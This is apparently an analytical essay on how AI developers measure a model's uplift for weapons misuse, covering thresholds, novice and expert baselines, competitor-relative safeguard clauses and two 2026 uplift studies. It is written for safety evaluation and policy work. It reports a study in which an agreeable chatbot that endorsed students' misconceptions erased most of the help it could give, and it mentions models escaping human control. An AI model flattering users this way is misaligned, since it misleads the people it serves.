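Users who can judge the advice still have to spend time checking it. Suppose a step takes two hours by hand, and checking the model's attempt takes one hour. If half the attempts succeed, the user needs two checks on average and saves no time. At a success rate of 90%, the average falls to 1.1 hours. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the savings grow when a model does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. If that check also takes one hour, three such steps would take 1.4 hours on average instead of six. It can be worth giving the model a step that a person does better, because handing that step back would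 require another check. The time saved can therefore stay near zero while the model improves, then rise quickly once the model is reliable enough to work through several steps. An absolute measure of performance would register the earlier improvement.

### When the model misleads its user

A model can also make people worse at steps they could have done well alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) tested 373 management consultants on a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of those working without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 71% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received guidance on how to prompt it. Graders nevertheless rated the GPT-4 users' answers as more coherent.

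Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

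Models often give no sign that an answer may be wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures the researchers examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when right, so even an expression of doubt may not be a useful sign of an error.

Misleading advice can hide how much a model is able to help people. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built two chatbots from the same model and asked 24 students to use both to fix faulty machine-learning programs. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected their misconceptions, but only 5% with the one that agreed with those misconceptions. Most students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable.

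A relative threshold would give no warning about the agreeable chatbot, even though different instructions could make the same model far more useful. An absolute threshold would give a warning if the model did well on test questions, which usually don't contain a user's mistaken beliefs. If the model also gave wrong answers during testing, neither threshold would detect its ability.

### When people can repeat, learn or buy a step

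In the soldering repair, the novice has one attempt at fitting the chip. If the novice can try again, practise or hire someone, the same model helps much more.

| Soldering repair | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at fitting | 2.8% | 4.3% | 1.5 points |
| Practice raises success at fitting to 50% | 28% | 43% | 15 points |
| Up to twenty attempts at fitting | 36% | 55% | 19 points |
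| A technician fits the chip | 51% | 77% | 26 points |

The model multiplies the novice's success rate by 1.5 in every row, so a threshold stated as a ratio would give the same result in each. The increase would meet a threshold of 25 percentage points only when the novice hires a technician.

Trying again helps only if the novice can tell that an attempt failed and the failure didn't ruin the amplifier. Asking a model the same question again also helps less than it would if the model's answers were independent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they got wrong every time.

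People disagree about how easily the weak step can be learned in biology, where many experts regard lack of hands-on experience as an important barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that beginners can pick up basic manual skills within weeks, but need years to develop the judgement to work out why something unfamiliar has failed. If so, a model that supplies this judgement provides what a novice would otherwise take years to learn. Their argument rests mainly on their own laboratory experience and on the number of students and amateurs who learn such skills, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a novice who had practised.

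The model may also leave people more time for the step it cannot do. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. If that extra time raised the novice's success at soldering from 5% to 15%, the whole repair would succeed 13% of the time, an uplift of 10 points. Here the ratio rises too, from 1.5 to 4.5, because only the novice with the model has the extra time.

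In all these versions of the soldering repair, the written test gives the first warning because the model already outscores the expert on it. An uplift trial gives a warning only if participants can practise, retry or hire help, as a determined person would.

Outside help can also make uplift smaller. If a technician diagnoses the fault in the plug-in repair, the novice succeeds 58% of the time without the model, and the model adds only about 3 percentage points. A trial where participants had to work alone would overstate how much the model adds for someone who could hire a technician.

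### When the model can do physical work

A model connected to robots or an automated laboratory might be able to do the hands-on step itself, but robots are still unreliable in ordinary surroundings. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Even a robot with that success rate at soldering would raise the novice's success at the whole repair from 2.8% to 10%.

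Automated laboratories are more orderly than homes, so robots may become reliable there sooner. Sequitur Research assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated laboratory project, so the result indicates what the model might do with excellent equipment, not what most people could do with the model today. In the system card that Turner quotes, OpenAI refers to "concerning uplift" on this test, even though the model worked without a person to help. The test measures *m*, and OpenAI would still need an estimate of *u* to calculate uplift.

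As the soldering robot improves, the written test gives the first warning, before the robot works at all. The next comes when uplift reaches 25 points, with the robot succeeding at 33% of its attempts. A developer that waited for the model alone to match the expert on the whole repair would get its warning last, when the robot succeeds at 77% of its attempts.

Once the robot is better than the novice at soldering, the model does every step and the novice only supplies the goal, so *a* equals *m*. Both thresholds then apply to the same success rate, which must reach 28% for an uplift of 25 points and 66% to match the expert.

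## Changes in who is compared and what tools they have

The result of a comparison can change even when the model stays the same, because the developer has chosen different people, those people have different tools, or their skills have changed. A relative uplift anchor depends on who gets help and what tools they already had. An absolute performance anchor doesn't depend on either, but it does depend on how skilled the reference experts are, which AI is also changing.

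### Who counts as a novice

Developers and researchers use the word "novice" for people with different training. OpenAI's novices have a background relevant to the task, but Anthropic's example, someone with a science or engineering degree, would include a civil engineer who last studied biology at school. In studies, who counts as a novice depends on recruitment. None of the 153 novices in the eight-week laboratory trial had more than two weeks of earlier hands-on laboratory experience. For a trial of written planning, Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

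Suppose people with different amounts of training try to recover the files from a damaged hard disk. Once somebody has connected the disk to a computer, the model alone succeeds 50% of the time. The numbers are invented.

| Who tries | Without the model (*u*) | With the model (*a*) | Uplift | Ratio | Does the model alone match them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with no training | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 | Yes |
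| Computing student | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 | Yes |
| IT technician | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | Yes |
| Data-recovery specialist | 85% | 88% | 3 points | 1.04 | No |

The model's uplift meets a 25-point threshold for students and technicians. Untrained people gain few points because most cannot connect the disk properly or describe what is wrong with it, and specialists gain few because they seldom fail even without the model. A threshold of a threefold increase would include untrained people and exclude technicians.

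A developer whose "novices" are half untrained people and half students would measure an average uplift of 17 points and conclude that the model was below the 25-point threshold, although the uplift for students alone is above it. The absolute threshold has the same problem because it depends on who counts as an "expert". The model matches a technician but not a data-recovery specialist, and a developer could reasonably call either an expert.

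### Uplift to experts and uplift to novices

Most thresholds for known biological threats refer to novices. One criticism is that uplift to experts matters more and comes sooner. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they can use a model's new ability soon after it appears. Novices may need a much better model before they can use the same ability. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would be warned only after experts had been benefiting for some time.

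Some past attackers had advanced training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. US investigators concluded that a senior Army biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

The disk example supports only part of this argument. Technicians gain ten times as many points as untrained people, so a weaker model would probably have brought technicians to the 25-point threshold first. But specialists gain almost nothing. The people who benefit soonest can do most of a job but lack one part of it, and many of them are not experts as the frameworks use the term.

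A success rate also leaves out speed. A specialist who recovers 85% of disks with or without the model might recover ten a week with it instead of two. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) would count that gain, because it defines uplift as how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of what people did when they misused it. The report covers real attackers rather than paid volunteers, but it has no control group, so Anthropic has to estimate what the same people would have managed without AI.

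#### How many people there are

The main reply to the criticism is that there are far more novices than experts. A country of 300 million people might have 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million would carry out a mass killing given the means, the country has 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 with a biology doctorate. If each makes one attempt and every success does equal harm, raising the whole population's success rate by 0.07 percentage points adds about as much expected harm as raising the experts' rate from 0% to 100%.

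That calculation treats everyone as a potential novice attacker, which is much broader than the frameworks' definitions. If 10 million people have a suitable technical background, there are 10 would-be attackers among them, and their success rate would have to rise by 2 percentage points to add as much harm as the experts. This is still a small uplift, so the reply still holds, but it assumes that experts and novices cause similar harm when they succeed. If an expert's weapon killed fifty times as many people as a novice's, the novices' success rate would have to rise by 100 percentage points. Nobody has good figures for how much harm each group would cause, or for whether experts are as likely as other people to want to attack.

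Anthropic relied on the size of the group when it revised its security standard in May 2025. It said that, for known weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of users getting access to a model without safeguards, which it considered more likely to happen through a reusable method of bypassing them than through theft of the model.

The number of novices who get help from a model matters only if they can act on that help. Skeptics usually cite tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments may give false reassurance if they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that people can overcome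 the barrier, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because those who try and fail are less likely to become known. Skill in chemistry also may not carry over to biology.

#### Where the frameworks put each group

Developers use both groups, but for different threats. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and known threats, while one clause of its Critical threshold concerns experts and novel threats. Anthropic makes a similar division and says it considers the sorts of teams that real threat actors could plausibly assemble. This division answers the criticism for novel weapons, where even experts start with a low *u* and have a lot to gain. It is a weaker answer for known weapons, because a person with several years of relevant experience may be too skilled to count as a novice but is not trying to make anything new.

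Uplift to experts is also harder to measure because experts vary so much. Two randomly chosen groups of ten could easily be unequal before the test starts. A crossover trial avoids this by having each expert do one task with the model and a matched task without it, with half of them starting with the model. If three experts score 20, 50 and 80 without the model and 30, 60 and 90 with it, each person's gain of 10 is clear even though their scores differ by up to 60. But experts who start with the model may remember what they learned from it, which raises their unaided scores and makes the uplift look smaller.

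Anthropic also considers whether a model meaningfully speeds up expert researchers' work when it assesses its threshold for novel weapons. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross this threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for the threshold since May 2026.

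### Frozen and rolling baselines

Even with the same people, uplift depends on the tools they have without the new model. A frozen baseline fixes those tools at a past date. A rolling baseline uses whatever tools are available at the time of the test, including earlier AI models. The table compares wordings from five companies. The Microsoft and Amazon wordings come from their 2025 frameworks, as excerpted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

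| Wording | Baseline | AI in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, help for novices | Tools available in 2021 | Only what existed in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons, May 2025 | "2023-level online resources" | Unclear |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, current | Best AI models of 2023, given as an example | Models up to 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | No generative AI | None |
| Microsoft, overall risk assessment | Currently available tools and information | Current open-weight models |
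| Amazon, weapons | Other public research and existing tools | Not excluded |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so it includes almost no AI that a novice would find useful. Anthropic's baseline includes the best models of 2023, such as GPT-4. It is unclear whether Anthropic's older phrase about online resources covered chatbots, which were online by then. For AI research, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline.

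Anthropic's May 2025 policy used the world in 2023 as the baseline for deciding whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic explained that it wanted to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating, but admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice. It used a rolling baseline, the present, to decide whether its safeguards worked. It had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their abilities compared with "other available tools".

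OpenAI's date may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

#### One model, two results

Students might recover a more badly damaged disk 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with last year's AI, and 20% with a new model.

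| Baseline | *u* | *a* | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 2021 | 5% | 20% | 4 | 15 points |
| Rolling | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 5 points |

If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the new model crosses it when compared with the frozen baseline but falls well short when compared with the rolling one. The choice of baseline doesn't affect whether the model crosses an absolute threshold.

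Measured against the frozen baseline, last year's AI had already tripled the success rate and crossed the threshold. Every later model that is at least as good will cross it too, even if it adds nothing to what students can already get. To distinguish between later models, a developer using a frozen baseline needs additional, higher thresholds, such as fivefold and tenfold.

#### Small steps on a rolling baseline

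A rolling baseline has the opposite weakness, because it can miss gains that accumulate across models. If each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.3 and then joins the baseline for the next, no model reaches a threshold of 1.5, even though two successive models together multiply the success rate by 1.69.

| Model | Success rate | Compared with the previous model | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
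| None (2021 tools) | 5.0% | – | 1 |
| First | 6.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 8.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 11.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 14.3% | 1.3 | 2.9 |

None of the four models reaches 1.5 on the rolling baseline, but together they raise the success rate by a factor of about 2.9 (1.3⁴). On the frozen baseline, the second model crosses the threshold. A single release with the same total progress would have far exceeded 1.5 on the rolling baseline too, so a developer could stay under a rolling threshold just by releasing improvements in smaller steps.

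The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep" and considers the choice of baseline an open question, particularly for decisions about deployment. It says static baselines are consistent and provide clear benchmarks, but warns that they could hold back a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Moving baselines let developers respond as the risks around them change.

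#### Which older models belong in a rolling baseline

A rolling baseline should include last year's AI only to the extent that an attacker could get harmful help from it. Students in a trial with a harmless task can use every model freely, but someone planning an attack may get refusals. If attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI and 15% with help from last year's models, but safeguards prevent nine in ten from getting that help, their average success rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6%. A new model without safeguards that raises the rate to 20% multiplies it by 3.3, which is much closer to the 4 measured against a frozen baseline than to the 1.33 measured against a rolling baseline that assumes full access.

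A trial that lets its control group use older models freely would therefore understate what the new model adds for an attacker, unless attackers can use those models too. They usually can if the weights are public. Microsoft's wording explicitly mentions only models with public weights, which is a sensible limit.

### The cost of freezing

Testers can withhold AI from a control group, but its members will still differ from people in 2021, before AI assistants were widely used. Some will remember things they learned from AI, and others will be out of the habit of searching forums and reading manuals. The web has changed too. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many pages are AI-written. Testers can block those answers and supply an archive of older pages, but this doesn't undo the changes in the participants.

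These changes can push the measured *u* in either direction. If the students in the example would have recovered 5% of disks in 2021, a group tested today without AI might recover 8% because its members have learned from AI, or 3% because they are out of practice. If the assisted group recovers 20%, the measured ratio would be 2.5 or 6.7 instead of 4. Researchers can't separate the two effects in a trial because they see only the combined result.

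People may also refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR's programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without it, and a longer or duller task would probably put off more people. An AI developer could reuse results from a control group tested years earlier, but the new participants might differ from the old ones, and the task might have become public since then.

Anthropic has already had to accept a loose match between an uplift trial and the threshold in its policy. The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers and listed one bioweapons uplift trial among them, in which Anthropic tested written planning. The control group had only basic internet resources and up to two days, while Anthropic's threshold at the time referred to the online resources of 2023 and to attackers with up to a year. The result might still be informative, but Anthropic would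 have had to explain how two days with the internet of 2025 bears on the comparison in its policy.

A rolling baseline is easier to test because participants can use their usual tools, but two trials a year apart measure uplift over different baselines. If the ratio is 1.5 in the first trial and 1.2 in the second, the newer model may still enable people to do more than the older one did.

### When the experts change

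An absolute anchor based on expert performance also depends on what tools the experts have. If experts score 60% on a test unaided and 80% with AI, a model that scores 70% outperforms the unaided experts but not the assisted ones. A threshold that refers only to "expert performance" could mean either. As experts use AI in more of their ordinary work, the assisted score better describes what they can do, but the unaided score is the better measure of the expertise that used to be hard to get without them.

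The standard becomes very hard to meet if the experts may use the model under test. A model working alone can then match them only if they add nothing to its work or make it worse. That could be a useful definition of full automation, but models would meet it much too late for it to serve as a warning about access to expertise.

In practice, a written test fixes the human level that models are compared with. OpenAI's pass mark on the Virology Capabilities Test stays at 31% however much virologists improve or decline. This keeps scores comparable over the years, but "matches an expert" gradually comes to mean matching an expert from the time the test was made.

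A developer that keeps testing people has to allow for their skills declining as well as improving. The table uses the same model throughout, and that model scores 58% alone. The uplift threshold is 25 percentage points, and the absolute threshold is matching experts. All the other success rates are for people working without AI, except the assisted rate.

| | Users unaided (*u*) | Users with the model (*a*) | Uplift | Experts (*e*) | Thresholds crossed |
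|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 44% | 24 points | 60% | Neither |
| People lose skills | 15% | 42% | 27 points | 55% | Both |
| People learn from AI | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 70% | Neither |

When people lose skills, the model crosses both thresholds without having improved. Users with the model are slightly less capable than before, because they have become worse at checking its answers. When people learn from AI, they can do more both with and without the model, but the uplift falls. If the purpose of the threshold is to track how many people can complete the task, uplift moves in the wrong direction in both cases. A threshold set at an assisted level of 45% would track this better, since users reach that level only after learning from AI, but it would not show how much of their success is due to the model.

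A frozen baseline would correct part of this. With *u* held at 20%, uplift is 22 points after the loss of skill and 30 after the gain, so it rises and falls with what people can do. But a developer can hold *u* at 20% only if somebody measured it before the skills changed.

### Uplift and marginal risk against competitors

Uplift on a rolling baseline differs from marginal risk, though the two are easy to confuse. The marginal risk of a release also depends on how many people attempt the harm, which other models they would use, and how well each developer protects its model.

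Suppose 100 people attempt a harmful task. They succeed 5% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with either of two equally capable models from competing companies. One company's safeguards work perfectly, and the other company has none. If the first company removes its safeguards, the added harm depends on how many of the 100 people were already using the competitor's model.

| People already using the competitor's model | Successes with the company's safeguards | Successes without them | Added by removing them |
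|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

The model's uplift over a baseline without AI is 15 points in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from zero to 15 extra successes. The competitor's release also doesn't change whether a model matches an expert. Marginal risk is therefore better suited to deciding on safeguards than to setting a capability threshold.

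Meta's former requirement that a model "uniquely enable" a threat put the comparison into the threshold itself. As Williams and colleagues quote the 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This creates a problem when two companies have equally capable models. An attacker refused by one can use the other, so neither model is necessary and, under a literal reading, neither crosses the threshold.

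The brief compares this kind of reasoning to an argument that asbestos mine owners could make. If a worker develops cancer after working in five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause it, each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable, and Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face a similar risk.

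#### The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires, under these conditions:

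- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions stop OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but they allow its safeguards to be nearly as weak as the weakest competitor's. If OpenAI blocks 95% of harmful requests and a competitor blocks 40%, OpenAI would still be more protective after dropping to 45%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent such a large reduction, and OpenAI does not define "meaningfully".

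Anthropic's rules for loosening its own restrictions have become broader and more procedural. In 2023, the company envisaged doing so only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By May 2025, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

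The current policy has no rule for when Anthropic may lower its safeguards for this reason. Instead, it requires disclosure when the company judges that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Anthropic's Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve it.

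Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. This guards against the worst use of the marginal argument, reporting a small addition and leaving out the large total. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the coverage of both the added and the total risk in the company's August 2026 report.

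#### For and against comparing with competitors

The argument for the comparison is that safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate users, yet prevent little harm if attackers go elsewhere. Anthropic adds that careful developers who stop while others continue lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier, so a fixed standard could leave the world less safe.

Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that principle compares new systems with good current practice. A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor is careless is using bad practice as its reference, and the brief notes that no airline could expect a regulator to accept that justification.

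A developer would also need to establish what its competitor's model can do, how well that model's safeguards work, and how total risk would change if its own safeguards became weaker. Companies find it difficult to assess capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required the safeguards it had applied. Competitors keep some of their safeguards secret, and commercial pressure makes it tempting to underrate them.

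Williams and colleagues argue that total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. The table above shows the effect of the first condition, since removing the safeguards adds six successes when 40 people don't use the competitor's model. If the other 60 could also raise their success rate from 20% to 25% by combining the two models, there would be three more successes. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models often have complementary strengths.

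The argument is even weaker for harms that don't depend on an attacker's choice. Bad health advice reaches more people when a second company lowers its standards, regardless of what the first has done. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

A developer can measure uplift against a frozen baseline without knowing anything about its competitors, and its standard does not drop if they are careless. However, it may keep strict safeguards long after everyone can get the same help elsewhere. Whether those safeguards are wasteful depends on how many people would switch to another source, and companies have little data on this.

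Comparison with competitors can also lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

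## Studies of written tests and planning tasks

The results of real trials also depend on who counts as a novice, which tools the control group has and how well the experts do. Two studies from 2026 tested people with and without AI models and compared their work with an expert standard, so each gives evidence about both relative uplift and absolute performance on the same tasks. Amazon and the evaluation firm Nemesys Insights found expert-level work in all four weapons domains they tested, but material uplift in only one. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio found large uplift on almost every test.

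### The Amazon and Nemesys Insights study

Amazon's weapons threshold requires both expert-level, interactive instruction and material uplift over public tools. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) split this threshold into separate tests and applied them to an unreleased model.

In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Most had a little relevant training. In biology, for example, they needed at least one college course in a subject such as genetics but could not have finished a biology degree. The researchers divided them into three groups:

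- The crossover group planned for six hours without the model, then revised their plans for four hours on a second day with it.
- The control group planned on the first day only, without the model.
- The treatment group planned on the first day only, with the model.

People without the model had a traditional search engine. The researchers measured uplift for new plans by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model. For revised plans, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

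At least two technical experts and two experts on the operations of violent groups then graded each plan without knowing who had used the model. They scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated the chances that each stage and the whole plan would succeed.

#### Two tests

A domain passes the test for material uplift if at least one of these measures improves for both new and revised plans. Each improvement has to meet two conditions:

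- It is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each measure when researchers test many of them.
- It is at least 10% of the measure's range, which means one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability.

For the test of expert-level instruction, the specialists rated each plan made with the model as far short of expert, near expert (like a doctoral student or teaching assistant), equal to an expert, or better than an expert. A domain passes if at least 10% of ratings are in the top two levels.

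The expert-level test measures an assisted level, although it sounds like an absolute performance anchor. The specialists rated plans that people produced with the model (*a*), and nobody rated plans the model wrote alone (*m*). The specialists also didn't rate the control group's plans on this scale, so nobody knows how often people with a search engine would have reached expert level.

#### Results

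| Domain | Participants | Ratings at expert level or above | Material uplift | Estimated chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No | 11% |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | No | 7% |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes | 23% |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No | 8% |

The participant numbers add up to 531, four more than the paper's total. The last column covers plans made with the model and gives the average estimate from whichever panel, technical or operational, was more pessimistic about delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear case, the material.

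All four domains passed the expert-level test, but only the radiological one passed the uplift test. The chemical and radiological domains had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, so the expert-level test could not have shown which had material uplift. High instruction ratings also didn't mean the specialists expected a plan to work. In the chemical domain, more than two-thirds of instruction ratings were at expert level or above, but the specialists estimated that the average plan had an 11% chance of success.

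Those estimates are rough. The technical experts put the biological plans' average chance of success at 7%, while the operational experts put it at 25%. Both panels were estimating the same outcome, and nobody could check which was closer.

The framework has two further tests, and a model reaches Amazon's threshold only if it passes every test. One checks the model's answers for instructional and technical keywords, which appeared in almost every plan's conversations. The other compares the estimated chance of success with the record of past attempts by real groups, so it is easier to pass in domains where attackers have usually failed. Radiological plans passed with an estimate of 23% because only 7% of known radiological plots had led to the use of a weapon, but they would have failed the biological standard of 26%.

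The radiological result is less clear than it appears in the table. The rule requires gains for both new and revised plans, but the paper reports significant gains only for new ones. The technical experts gave new radiological plans made with the model an average 28% chance of success and revised ones 17%, even though the people revising had spent four more hours on the task. These people may have kept weak ideas from their first attempts that people who started with the model never adopted.

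Amazon had apparently described the same study six months earlier. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report a Nemesys trial with nearly 800 participants that also found uplift only in the radiological domain. They write that the model remained below the overall threshold. But the threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes radiological weapons, so a literal reading would put the model above it. Amazon responded to the finding by adding safeguards, and a retest found that the model no longer met the criteria.

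### Whether the uplift rule is too strict

An attacker needs only one effective way to use a model. A model that helps beginners write good plans from scratch could fail to meet Amazon's rule because it doesn't improve plans they have already written. This could happen in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for new and revised plans in at least one domain. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but gave no technical uplift.

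However, the requirement for revised plans is easier to meet than it looks, because no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement on the second day includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours and a night's sleep. A control group that revised with a search engine would have separated the model's effect from the effect of extra time and rest.

The minimum gain of 10% is much harder to reach for probabilities of success than for quality scores. The technical experts gave biological plans made with the model a 7% chance of success. Even if the unaided plans had no chance, the gain would be at most 7 points, so this measure could not have reached the minimum. Biology could still have reached it on another measure, such as the accuracy of one stage.

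The correction for multiple tests also makes real gains easier to miss. Suppose the researchers test 30 measures, and scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20. With groups the size of those for new biological plans (49 people with the model and 90 without), a measure would have to improve by about 11 points to be significant. A true gain of 10 points would be significant on a given measure only about 37% of the time. If the chance were the same and independent for revised plans, the gain would be significant in both comparisons 14% of the time. The model would have more than one opportunity to meet this standard, since any of the 30 measures can qualify.

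Without a correction, though, the test would raise too many false alarms. If the model had no effect and the 30 measures were independent, at least one would appear significant 79% of the time in a single comparison. Requiring both new and revised plans to improve would already remove most of these false alarms, so also applying the correction and a minimum gain seems excessive for a rule that decides when to add safeguards. Missing a dangerous model usually does more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards and retesting. The rule is better suited to confirming that a model has a substantial effect. Gupta and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they recommend investigating several results that did not meet the rule, including the expert-level nuclear plans.

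*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends that studies describe how AI changes what people do, on the grounds that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. Developers do need one when they decide whether to release a model, but they could base it on the estimated gain and its uncertainty instead of a pass or fail on each measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state clearly what an uplift experiment has the statistical power to show. For Amazon's biological result, that would mean giving the largest gain the study could easily have missed.

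The choice of participants may also have reduced the measured uplift. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, partly out of concern that their existing ability would inflate the effect. But existing ability raises results both with and without the model, so it doesn't by itself increase the difference between them. People with half the necessary skills may gain the most from a model, but the biological test excluded anyone with a completed biology degree.

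### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used questions and coding problems with definite answers or scoring criteria, so its results depend less on experts' guesses about whether a plan would work. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, but two separate groups did different parts.

Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and working without them, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. All the comparisons with experts come from this group. The other 47 people had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, either with models or without.

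Novices working with models could choose among several leading mid-2025 systems, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those working without models could search the web but had to turn off AI-written answers.

#### Uplift

Overall, the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right to wrong answers) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, or about three and a half times the accuracy without models. If accuracy without models is 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with them.

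The table gives four of the individual results. The coding task comes from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, which tests the use of biological software and laboratory automation.

| Task | Without models (*u*) | With models (*a*) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
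| Best result on a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The virology test has the highest ratio, but the coding task has by far the largest difference. Only the virology ratio exceeds five, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety.

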